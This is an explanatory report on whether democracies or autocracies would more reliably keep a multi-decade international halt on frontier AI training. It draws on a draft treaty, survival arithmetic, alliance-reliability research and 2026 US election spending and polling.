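# Democracies and autocracies as keepers of a decades-long halt on frontier AI

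## What a long halt on frontier AI asks of a government

A halt on frontier AI would be an international agreement to stop AI development beyond a set limit for many years. No such agreement exists. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these systems by training neural networks on thousands of specialized chips. People who want a halt fear that the companies will build superintelligence, AI far better than humans at every intellectual task, before anyone knows how to control it.

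An agreement to halt frontier AI for decades would have to outlast the leaders who signed it. Political scientists have long debated which kinds of government keep their international promises, mostly promises about alliances, trade and weapons. Democracies hold regular elections, and a new leader may not want to keep the last one's promises. An autocracy can keep the same ruler for thirty years, but fewer people at home can hold that ruler to a promise, and outsiders see less of what the state is doing. Which weakness matters more depends partly on what a halt would require governments to do.

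### What a state would have to do

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a fairly concrete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with fifteen articles and commentary. MIRI is an American nonprofit whose researchers have long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. The United States and China would lead the agreement and together form its Executive Council, where each would hold a veto.

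The draft's central obligation is a cap on the size of training runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs. Each state would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP on its territory, whoever conducts them. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would submit its code and data in advance and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The cap is strict enough that it would have ruled out V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train and was near the frontier in August 2025.

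Governments can't enforce a cap unless they know where the chips are. Each state would therefore have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and move it into a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would exempt hobbyists and cover almost every business that trains large models. Governments would also track new chips from the factory onward.

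Private companies own most of this hardware, so a government that signed would be promising that others will comply. Each state would create or empower an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish those who break the rules, and its legislature would pass any laws the penalties require. The bans cover both training and research, including research on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, few enough for a determined government to keep track of.

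Much of what a long halt would require of a government has precedents in US law. Congress passed a law in 1998 to bind US companies to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it amended the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. The legal basis for banning research is weaker. US law has restricted information about nuclear weapons since 1946, even when private citizens produce it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that violates freedom of speech.

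The obligations would also grow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for ten years, a training run at the legal cap would achieve what takes roughly 6×10^28 FLOP at the start of the halt. The research bans should slow this trend, but the drafters expect some progress despite them, so they let a technical body propose tighter limits. Emergency changes would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved them. A government would thus have to consent repeatedly to new restrictions on an industry already burdened by the old ones.

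### Why some proposals run for decades

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement of unlimited duration that members can leave on twelve months' notice. They expect that it may need to last decades, because nobody knows how long it will take to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but it might also end before the problem is solved. They would consider lifting the limits once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that the methods worked.

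Another argument for a halt lasting decades is that alignment may need more capable researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), suspect that today's scientists are not capable enough to solve it. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, they propose using biotechnology to raise some researchers above Einstein's level. They do not expect these researchers to win a race against AI companies, and the plan would need many of them working for years or decades, so AI development would have to stop first. If enhancement happened before birth, the researchers would also have to grow up. A reader's comment on *New cause area*, an online post about amplifying human intelligence, estimates that this would take 20 to 25 years. The commenter meant this as an objection, since advanced AI might arrive sooner, but the estimate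 also implies that a halt relying on this plan would have to last at least that long.

Others propose much shorter halts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, analyses proposals such as Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, also favours a pause of some years in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He calculates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He weighs this gain against the deaths and other catastrophes that safe superintelligence might have prevented in the meantime. He thinks the first few years of a pause would easily pass this test, but is less sure about decades. The case for a twenty-year halt therefore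 depends on alignment being very hard. Anyone who expects AI systems to do most of the alignment research well has little reason to ask governments for such a long commitment.

### Three ways to fail

A state can stop keeping a halt in three ways, and different features of its government bear on each.

In an open withdrawal, a state announces that it is leaving. North Korea left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons this way, and in 2019 the United States left its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles, citing Russian violations. An announcement at least warns the other parties. The warning is more useful when the breakout time is long, meaning the time a state needs, after it stops complying, to build an AI system beyond the agreed limit. A country with many working AI chips could have a short breakout time, which is why Scher and colleagues would make a departing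 state give up or disable its large clusters.

In a covert violation, a state stays in the agreement and secretly breaks it, for instance by training a model on chips it never declared. Carlsmith thinks a rival could detect new data centres fairly well. He is much less confident that a rival could detect research on algorithms, which needs less equipment and leaves fewer physical traces.

Lax enforcement occurs when a government means to comply but does not make its own firms or officials obey. An agency may lack staff, or a provincial official may protect a local employer. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how an AI treaty might fail in China, warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to apply even national law consistently. But it also notes that in China's civil nuclear industry, domestic regulators without real independence work alongside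 international inspectors, by most accounts successfully. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about enforcement wherever a government makes a sincere effort.

A government's sincerity about the halt is hard to judge from abroad. Foreign inspectors who find an undeclared cluster may not be able to tell whether the government hid it, missed it or preferred not to look. Other states need to know which, so that they can help a government that missed a cluster and deter one that hid it.

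### How researchers classify governments

In a democracy, citizens choose their rulers in elections that incumbents can lose. This report counts all other governments as autocracies, which differ in who can restrain the leader. In a party-based autocracy, senior members of the ruling party can constrain or replace the leader. In a military autocracy, a group of officers decides who rules and keeps some influence over policy. In a personalist autocracy, one ruler controls appointments, the security forces and policy, and no party or army can check that ruler. Ruling monarchies, such as Saudi Arabia's, usually form a separate category.

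Much of the research uses two datasets. One comes from the Polity project, founded by the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr, which gives each country a yearly score from −10 for the most autocratic to +10 for the most democratic. Its coders look at how a country fills its highest office, how far other institutions limit the executive, and how freely people can compete for power. Researchers commonly treat a country with a score of +6 or more as a democracy.

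Polity scores countries on a single scale, so a party committee and a lone strongman can receive the same low score. Barbara Geddes, another political scientist, proposed in 1999 that researchers sort autocracies by the group that controls office and policy. She, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz later published a dataset of 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, using the categories above and some hybrids. The dataset gives each regime one label for its entire duration, which is awkward when a ruler gradually takes power from a party, as many observers think Xi Jinping has done in China. The three have since added a yearly index of personalism.

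The choice of dataset limits what a study can show. A researcher who uses only Polity scores can compare democracies with autocracies in general, but cannot test whether personalist rulers are the worst at keeping agreements.

### The arithmetic of duration

Even a state that is unlikely to end the halt in any one year can become likely to end it over enough years. Political scientists and statisticians use the term hazard for the chance that an agreement ends in a given year, if it has lasted until then. Suppose the halt needs n states, and each has the same hazard h every year of ending it through any of the three failures. The chance that one state gets through a year is 1−h, so its chance of getting through T years is (1−h)^T. If the states fail independently, the halt survives T years with probability (1−h)^(nT).

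| Yearly hazard per state | One state, 20 years | Two states, 5 years | Two states, 20 years | Two states, 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 95% | 82% | 67% |
| 1% | 82% | 90% | 67% | 45% |
| 2% | 67% | 82% | 45% | 20% |
| 5% | 36% | 60% | 13% | 2% |

A hazard of 2% means one failure every fifty years on average, which would be a good record for most kinds of policy. But two states with that hazard would more likely than not fail to complete a twenty-year halt. For a 90% chance of success, each would need a hazard of about 0.26%, or one failure in roughly 380 years. The percentages in the table are only illustrations, because nobody has measured these hazards for AI.

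When states have different hazards, their chances of keeping the halt multiply. If one has a yearly hazard of 1% and the other 3%, the halt has about a 44% chance of lasting twenty years, almost the same as when both have a hazard of 2%. Eliminating the 1% hazard would raise that chance to 54%, while eliminating the 3% hazard would raise it to 82%. Most of the possible improvement therefore lies with the weaker keeper, so it is worth knowing which kind of government that is.

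The formula is a starting point, but several of its assumptions are shaky, including that the hazard stays constant. Gan argues that a pause would become harder to sustain over time, because the world would keep accumulating chips and a secret project could reach the frozen frontier sooner. In Gan's illustrative model, a country that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up at the beginning of a pause but less than six after two years, and voluntary cooperation stops being worthwhile for the parties in the nineteenth month. Cheaper monitoring delays that point. The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months during the pause, whereas Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council limit chip production, so the difficulty should grow more slowly under their proposal. The hazard could also fall if agencies gain experience and investors move their money elsewhere.

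It is also doubtful that the two states' exits would be independent. A war or an economic crisis could push both out in the same year. Such shocks make the formula too pessimistic for given hazards: if two states with a 2% annual hazard always failed together, their halt would have a 67% chance of lasting twenty years, not 45%. Mutual suspicion makes the halt less likely to last, because it raises the hazards. Carlsmith compares AI restraint to a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best to cooperate if the other will and to defect if the other will not. A government that merely expects its rival to leave therefore has a reason to prepare its own exit.

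The number of indispensable states is also debatable. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only America paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without wider enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. At least two states are therefore indispensable. Their team at MIRI argues that a coalition doesn't need every country to join if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. But one Taiwanese company makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company makes all the lithography machines the factories need. If Taiwan and the Netherlands count as indispensable, n rises to four, and at an annual risk of 2% per state the chance of reaching twenty years drops to 20%.

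Finally, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) distinguishes an agreement that ends because it has achieved its purpose from one that a signatory abandons early. Only the early exit belongs in the hazard. The hazard also should not include a breach that inspectors catch and a government corrects. If violations are covert, though, a halt may have failed years before anyone finds out.

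### The case against each kind of government

People who think democracies would be worse at keeping a halt start from changes of leadership. The United States will hold five presidential elections in any twenty years, and each could bring in someone who campaigned against the halt. The harms of a halt are easy to see, since companies lose revenue and patients may wait longer for treatments that better AI could have found. The benefit is harder to see because it is a disaster that does not happen. In a democracy, the people harmed by the halt can lobby, fund candidates and vote. An autocrat who has decided that superintelligence threatens the regime can ignore them, and may still be in office when the halt is due to end.

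The opposing view is that autocracies are worse, and personalist ones worst of all. A democratic leader who breaks a public commitment may face audience costs, meaning a loss of political support at home. That leader may also need the consent of veto players, the people or bodies, such as a legislature, that can block a change in policy. Journalists, courts and opposition parties make a secret program harder to run. A personalist ruler faces few of these obstacles. The promise lasts as long as the ruler finds it useful, and even a long-serving ruler can change course overnight. When the ruler dies or loses power, the country's institutions may not treat a largely personal promise as binding.

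The complaint about democracies is mostly that they might openly withdraw from the halt, while the complaint about autocracies is more that they might secretly violate it. These complaints could both be correct. They conflict only over which kind of government is more likely overall to break the halt, by either route.

AI governance writers tend to raise one worry or the other without comparing types of government. Carlsmith lists changes in political leadership among the reasons a multi-decade halt would be hard to sustain. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe a "type shift problem": a signal of good intentions loses credibility because the people in charge, or their aims, can change. They are discussing an American promise not to use powerful AI against other countries' survival, but the same reasoning applies to a promise not to build it. Finke adds that governments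 will probably revise their views of AI's risks and benefits faster than their views on most subjects. There is already some evidence of this. Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, reports that the G7 group of large democracies turned in 2025 from AI's risks to an almost exclusive interest in its benefits, chiefly because of the Trump administration.

The worry about autocracies appears mostly as distrust of China. Carlsmith doubts that the United States could rule out a secret, state-backed Chinese research effort, and fears that restraint might give authoritarian governments an advantage. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause more bluntly, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, 2026). Neither argument is specifically about personalist rule, and Bessent's would apply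 equally to a rival with free elections that Washington distrusted as much.

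## How a change of elected government can end a commitment

People doubted that democracies could keep a consistent foreign policy long before anyone proposed a halt on AI. In *Democracy in America*, which he began publishing in 1835, Alexis de Tocqueville wrote that foreign policy exposes almost all the defects of democratic institutions. He thought democracies were suited to peaceful government and to "an occasional effort of remarkable vigor", but not to enduring hardship for years.

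Tocqueville argued that enthusiasm will carry people into danger, but they persevere only if they can see what the sacrifice is for, and voters often can't see that far ahead. Until the benefit arrives, each sacrifice also hurts poor citizens more than rich ones. His main example was the War of Independence. Americans gave up tea at the start, but as the war dragged on they paid little tax and sent few recruits, although they still wanted independence. He found something similar in peacetime. An acquaintance in Philadelphia blamed cheap liquor for almost all American crime, and Tocqueville asked why legislators did not tax brandy. The acquaintance replied that any legislator who voted for the tax would lose his seat.

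This evidence is thin. Tocqueville could study only one democracy, about fifty years old, and he compared it with European aristocracies and monarchies, not with a modern one-party state. An editor later noted in his book that Americans on both sides of the Civil War had made enormous sacrifices. Tocqueville thought democracies were better than kings or nobles at correcting their mistakes, but that they learned only from experience, and he warned that a nation might perish before it learned. People who fear superintelligence would count abandoning a halt as a mistake that could be fatal in this way.

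### From an election to a withdrawal

An election can end a commitment even when few voters have changed their minds, because a narrow win for the other party puts different people in charge. This is a separate risk from the one that worried Tocqueville, that a people would grow tired of its own policy. A twenty-year halt that began in 2027 would span five US presidential elections, from 2028 to 2044. Because of the two-term limit, President Trump cannot run in 2028, and at least three new presidents would take office before the halt was due to end.

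Most changes of president leave most treaties in place. An election would normally end a halt only if the winner depended on a different supporting coalition, the groups whose backing keeps a leader in office. A vice president who wins with the same donors, unions and regions as the outgoing president has most of the same reasons to keep the halt.

The new leader must also value the agreement less than the previous one did, and a change of party does not guarantee that. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) used the magazine's ratings of every member of Congress, from 1 for an AI sceptic to 5 for an AI booster. Republicans and Democrats had similar averages on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and differed sharply only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. If those ratings are right, the parties were not yet far apart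 on the questions that matter most to a halt, though a treaty could divide them by giving them something specific to fight over.

For a new government to end the commitment, leaving must also be legally easy. In the United States, leaving a treaty is much easier than joining one. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, but it does not say who may end one, and presidents have withdrawn from several without asking the Senate. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows withdrawal on twelve months' notice, so if a president gave notice on inauguration day in January 2029, the United States would be out in January 2030. American laws against large training runs would stay in force until Congress repealed them, but a president who disliked them could appoint officials with little interest in enforcing them.

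Finally, the leader has to actually withdraw from the halt. A candidate who campaigned against it may learn in office that China would resume development the same week, and decide that staying is less bad than leaving.

Some invented numbers show how these steps combine. Suppose an election has a one-in-two chance of bringing in a leader with a different supporting coalition, such a leader has a one-in-three chance of wanting to leave, and a leader who wants to leave has a one-in-two chance of doing so. Each election then carries a one-in-twelve chance of withdrawal, and the halt has about a 65% chance of surviving all five elections. A state with a constant 2% yearly chance of withdrawal would be about as likely to stay in over the same period. Halving any one of the three chances would raise the figure to 81%, so a treaty designer who can't influence elections can get the same benefit by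 making exit harder.

The risk that an election ends the commitment would be concentrated in the months after an inauguration, and everyone would know the dates in advance. Foreign governments can follow American polls, so their suspicion would probably rise before each vote.

One president who opposes the halt can end it within a single term, even after four presidents have kept it going. A later president could try to rejoin, but only if the other parties were still willing and nobody had crossed the limit in the meantime.

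### Why a democracy might sign promises it will not keep

In the 1990s many political scientists thought such worries were overblown, because alliances between democracies tended to last longer than others. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, argued that states choose which relationships to make into treaties, and that a government gains more from a formal promise when others doubt its word. In their phrase, democracies are "most improved" by formal commitments. The longer life of democratic alliances could therefore be a selection effect, reflecting democracies' greater need for treaties rather than greater reliability.

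Gartzke and Gleditsch offered two explanations of why a democracy's promises might be unreliable. One is based on turnover in government. A government that expects to lose power some day wants its policies to survive, so it signs agreements that make them hard to reverse. Its successor inherits commitments it may never have wanted. An autocrat who expects to rule for decades has less reason to bind a successor.

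Suppose a halt is worth 6 points to the governing party over a term in office, while the opposition loses 4 points from it when it governs. With no treaty, the halt lasts until the opposition wins. If the opposition would lose 5 points by leaving a treaty, it will reluctantly stay. If it would lose only 3, it will leave. The governing party had a motive to sign in either case, so its signature is weak evidence of what the country will do after the next election. Foreign governments need to know how much the opposition would lose by leaving.

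The other explanation is about voters' attention. Following foreign policy takes time, and one citizen's vote rarely changes it, so most people don't follow it, and organized groups with a lot at stake shape the agreement. Voters start to pay attention when the promise becomes burdensome and visible, which for a military alliance usually means that the ally is at war and wants help. The government then has to weigh voters' wishes against those of the group that wanted the alliance.

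Suppose an alliance brings one industry $500 and costs each of 1,000 citizens $1. Understanding the issue would take each citizen $5 worth of effort, so nobody makes the effort, and the industry gets its alliance although the public loses twice as much as the industry gains. If a war then raises the cost to $20 a person, the issue becomes worth understanding, and the majority wants to leave the alliance. A promise can fail this way without a change of leader, but an election gives the majority an obvious opportunity to end it.

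### How democratic allies behaved

Gartzke and Gleditsch tested the argument by looking at whether allies fought alongside their partners, not how long alliances lasted. Their results suggested that democracies were less reliable allies. Other political scientists dispute this, and Brett Ashley Leeds and her colleagues have found the opposite.

Intervention is a rough measure of reliability. Defence pacts often apply only to certain attackers or regions, so a state can stay out of its partner's war without breaking any promise. If democracies tended to sign narrower pacts than autocracies, counting interventions would understate their reliability. How often states broke the terms of their treaties matters more for a halt.

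Data on wartime intervention may also make democracies look less reliable than they are. An aggressor is more likely to attack a country whose allies look unreliable, so if democracies' most credible pacts prevented wars, those pacts would rarely appear in the data.

In a later paper, *Why Democracies Aren’t More Reliable Alliance Partners*, Nieman and Gibler (2023) take a position between the two camps. They attribute NATO's reliability to its members' geopolitical situation and opportunities to break their promises, rather than to shared values. On that view, the type of government matters less than what a state would gain by leaving and how easily it could leave. A democracy with a short breakout time and a rival it distrusted would be unlikely to keep a halt, but an autocracy in the same position might be no better.

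Alliances are also an imperfect guide because an ally has to send soldiers to fight, often within weeks, and a government that does nothing has failed to help. Under a halt, once the laws and inspectors are in place, the ban stays in force even if the president is distracted or Congress is deadlocked. The alliance record therefore probably exaggerates the danger that a democracy would suddenly drop a halt. The argument about organized interests may apply better to AI, since the industry is rich and has an obvious interest in the outcome.

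### Industry money in American elections

With alliances, an organized group obtains a promise while few people are watching, and the wider public abandons it when keeping it becomes a burden. With a halt, the roles could be reversed, with a frightened public demanding it and AI companies working against it once attention had faded. Even without a withdrawal, a looser limit on training runs, a small inspection budget or a sympathetic head of the enforcement agency would give the companies much of what they wanted.

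Part of the industry already has an organization that could do this. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, is a network of super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to the news outlet NOTUS. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of the largest donors. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. It also aims to punish lawmakers who push for state rules (Stan 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

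Some of the early spending fits the idea of an inattentive public. The Texas Tribune (2026) found AI super PACs running advertisements that did not mention AI in Texas congressional races. A group that expects voters to dislike its cause has good reason to talk about something else. The evidence is only suggestive, since any super PAC will use whatever message helps its candidate.

The industry is also divided. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported in June that groups on its side had spent nearly $28 million on the year's elections, compared with $22 million by groups favouring faster innovation. But stronger safeguards fall far short of a halt, which would stop Anthropic's frontier development along with everyone else's. Public First's current funders might not support a decades-long halt.

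The two networks fought hardest over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where one of the candidates was Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Leading the Future may have helped to defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

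The publicity then began to hurt the spenders. By June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), the industry's spending had made AI a more visible issue. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that the two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries but became much more cautious afterwards. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest exception was the $4.8 million that committees linked to Leading the Future spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

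This is roughly what Gartzke and Gleditsch's second explanation would predict. Organized money has the most influence when voters aren't paying attention to an issue, and less once they care about it. But 2026 is a weak test, because Republicans had other problems that year, including high prices and accusations of corruption. Newsweek rated 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans as AI boosters, but that figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats.

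An industry's influence is most visible in elections, but lobbyists more often shape the details on which a halt would depend, such as inspection budgets and the definition of a training run. Lobbyists work between elections and attract less notice, so AI companies could weaken enforcement even after a series of election results that went against them.

### Voters who want AI to slow down

In 2026 American voters were more willing to slow AI down than their president was, although the argument that democracies are weak keepers often assumes that voters will be the ones who want to leave the halt. In a September poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a polling organization at the University of Chicago, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose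 "too quickly". Another poll that month found that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

Trump opposes slowing down because he fears China would gain an advantage. The public seems less moved by that argument. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, cited a survey in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which a halt would forbid.

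Some of this feeling turned into votes in the November midterms. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 41 local ballot measures in ten states dealt with data centres, and that voters chose restrictions or bans in all but one. In an October poll of Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, 71% of residents favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Democratic campaigns and allied groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, compared with the $79 million that AI super PACs on both sides spent on congressional races.

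A change of government can bring in leaders who want more restraint. Gina Hinojosa, who won the election for governor of Texas, campaigned for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Nationally, Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) lists opposition to data centres among the forces that shaped key races. A president who wanted to abandon a popular halt would have to take results like these into account.

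The voters' main complaints were about water, electricity, land and noise, so their votes should not be read as support for a halt on frontier AI. A data centre that only runs existing models can cause all of these problems and still be legal under a cap on training. Someone who votes against a local data centre because of an electricity bill may have no opinion about superintelligence, and might stop objecting if the company paid for its own power supply.

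The polls also measure opinion before anyone has lived with the drawbacks of a halt. People can say that AI is moving too fast without being willing to accept twenty years without better models while other countries may be cheating. Tocqueville's Americans were enthusiastic at the start too. It is unclear how voters would enforce their preference, because neither party has a clear lead in trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. With trust so evenly split between the parties, many people who wanted to keep the halt could still vote for a candidate who would end it, because they cared more about prices or immigration.

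Public attention might be hardest to sustain if the halt worked. Frontier models would stop improving, fewer large data centres would go up, and people would have fewer reasons to think about AI. The companies would still know what they were losing, unless their investors had put their money elsewhere. An open withdrawal would put the issue back in the news, which is risky for a president if most voters still favour the halt. Lax enforcement would attract much less attention, so a government under pressure from the industry might prefer to stay in the treaty and search less hard for violations.

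## What holds democracies to agreements, and how good the evidence is

An American president who wanted to leave a halt could legally do so, but would still have to deal with Congress, the courts, the civil service and voters at the next election. Many political scientists think that restraints like these make democracies dependable partners. Most of their evidence comes from military alliances. Democracies have fairly clearly broken alliances less often than autocracies have, but it is much less clear that elections and legislatures are the reason. Alliances also differ from a halt in several important ways.

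### The restraints on a new leader

Veto players can stop a leader from changing policy even when the leader's own supporters want the change. In *Book Talk*, an interview about her research on changes of leader, Mattes (2023) gives an example from President Trump's first term, when he wanted to lift sanctions on Russia and Congress did not let him. She also partly credits Congress, which voted overwhelmingly in support of NATO, with keeping the United States in an alliance that Trump often attacked.

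Veto players would be a mixed benefit to a halt, because legislators who can refuse to repeal a domestic ban on large training runs can often refuse to tighten it too. Veto players are most useful for a promise that stays the same for decades.

Ratification forces a government to find support for a treaty before it takes effect. The governing party in the US almost never holds two-thirds of the Senate, so a ratified treaty usually begins with some support from the opposition. That partly answers the worry, raised by Gartzke and Gleditsch, that a government might sign an agreement to bind opponents who never wanted it. A president could do that more easily through an executive agreement, which needs nobody else's consent. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015), in *Careful Commitments*, add that the legislators who ratify treaties have a personal reason for caution, because many hope to govern later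 and do not want to inherit a promise they would have to break.

Elections can discourage sudden changes of policy. Two candidates who each need half the vote both have to appeal to people near the median voter, who has equal numbers of voters on either side. The coalitions that support successive leaders also tend to overlap. Mattes contrasts the United States, where a leader needs about half the vote, with oligarchies where the backing of 5% of the population may be enough. If each leader drew supporters at random, half of a new American president's supporters would also have backed the previous one, compared with one in twenty in the oligarchy. Real coalitions are not random, and the overlap may be small in a polarized country, but it can also be large. When Olaf Scholz succeeded Angela Merkel as German chancellor in 2021, his Social Democrats had just been part of her government, and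 German foreign policy changed little until Russia invaded Ukraine.

Courts and civil servants can also obstruct a leader. South Africa's government tried to leave the International Criminal Court, but a court ruled that it needed parliament's approval, and the country stayed in. President Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines announced that he would move away from the United States and towards China. The shift largely didn't happen, which Mattes attributes partly to a bureaucracy that was used to working with Washington. A halt would create officials, such as chip inspectors and licensing staff, with expertise and careers tied to the agreement. They could slow down a hostile president, though probably not for a full term.

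Audience costs depend on voters punishing a leader who breaks a promise, and voters may do so even when they wanted to escape the promise themselves. Chiba and colleagues relay an explanation from the political scientists Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith. Breaking a promise damages the country's reputation, and foreign governments may trust a new leader more than the one responsible. Voters can therefore welcome the breach and still gain by replacing the leader. Replacing a leader is much easier and safer in a democracy, so democratic leaders have more to fear. Survey experiments lend this some support, as respondents were far more willing to back military action for an ally than for a country that wasn't one, and they gave the promise as a reason.

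Audience costs probably restrain a leader least just after an election that the halt's opponents have won, because a president who campaigned on leaving would be keeping a promise to supporters. They also depend on the public noticing a breach, and Chiba and colleagues accept that few voters know what a treaty contains. A leader gets into trouble when political opponents can persuade the public that the country's honour is at stake, which is harder when the breach is lax enforcement.

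### Alliances after a change of government

The most direct test of these restraints is Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*. Using data from 1919 to 2001, they identified leaders who came to power with the support of different domestic groups from their predecessors, then checked whether their countries' bilateral alliances ended early. A change of supporting coalition was associated with decisions to abandon alliances before their scheduled end dates in non-democracies, but had no effect in democracies.

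If the same were true of a halt, fears that a new American president would abandon it would be largely misplaced. But a study can miss a small effect, and small effects would add up because democracies change coalitions often. Suppose an autocracy changes its coalition once in thirty years, with a 20% chance that the new leader abandons an agreement. A democracy changes its coalition four times in the same period, with a 5% chance each time. The agreement then has an 80% chance of surviving in the autocracy and an 81% chance in the democracy. These numbers are invented, but they show why a low risk at each change is not enough to make democracies the better keepers.

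Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, a manuscript that appeared in revised form the following year, sorted 304 bilateral alliances from 1816 to 1989 by their fate to study how alliances ended as well as when. A short alliance may simply have done its job, but earlier researchers had often treated a long life as a sign of reliability.

| How the alliance ended | Number | Average life |
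|---|---|---|
| A member violated or abandoned it | 105 | 8.8 years |
| The members renegotiated its main obligations | 75 | 14.3 years |
| It reached its scheduled end | 47 | 7.9 years |
| A member lost its independence | 33 | 11.2 years |
| It was still in force, or a similar pact replaced it | 44 | – |

Leeds and Savun estimated that the risk of violation was 55% lower when alliance members were democracies. Their measure counts an alliance's democratic members (none, one or two), and the coefficient they report implies a 55% reduction for each one. An alliance between two democracies would therefore have a 79% lower risk than one between two autocracies. Only 7% of the alliances in the sample, or about 21, were between two democracies, while 29% had one democratic member. The 79% figure therefore depends on few cases, and on the assumption that the second democracy reduces the risk by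 the same proportion as the first.

The statistical models covered about 3,900 alliance-years, so 105 violations amount to around 2.7% a year. If the three groups differed as the model implies, the yearly risk of violation was about 3.5% for two autocracies, 1.6% for a mixed pair and 0.7% for two democracies. Their chances of going twenty years without a violation would be roughly 49%, 72% and 87%. A halt led by the United States and China would involve a mixed pair. This rough calculation ignores every other way an alliance can end and many other differences between the groups, so it only illustrates how much the 55% would matter if it applied to AI.

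Part of the democratic advantage depends on a country remaining a democracy. Leeds and Savun counted a state as democratic only if it was a democracy both when it signed and in the year they were examining. They also found that a marked change in a member's political institutions raised by 53% the risk that an alliance would end early, through violation or renegotiation. The alliances that ended had lasted nine years on average, and a treaty that must last for decades faces more of these changes.

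Governments had formally ratified 76% of the alliances. Contrary to the study's hypothesis, these were not significantly less likely to end in violation than alliances based on executive agreements or exchanges of notes, but they were harder to renegotiate. That would be a drawback for a halt, whose limits would have to change as the technology did, and ratification would add little reliability in return.

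### UN votes, sanctions and trade

Alliances are a narrow basis for judging whether democracies keep a steady foreign policy. In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, Leeds and Mattes (2022) therefore compared alliances with voting in the United Nations General Assembly, economic sanctions and trade. They used about a century of data on every country with more than 500,000 people. The four policies differ in how sharply they divide society, how much a leader can decide alone and whether international law makes them binding.

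The results for alliances, UN votes and sanctions supported their argument. New leaders with different supporting coalitions were more likely to change policy, especially in non-democracies, and democracies were at least as consistent overall. For sanctions, however, Mattes says that the effect of a new coalition appears only when the United States, an unusually steady user of sanctions, is excluded. A separate study, *Leader Turnover, Institutions, and Voting at the UN General Assembly*, also found that changes of leader shifted countries' votes most in non-democracies where leaders relied on small coalitions.

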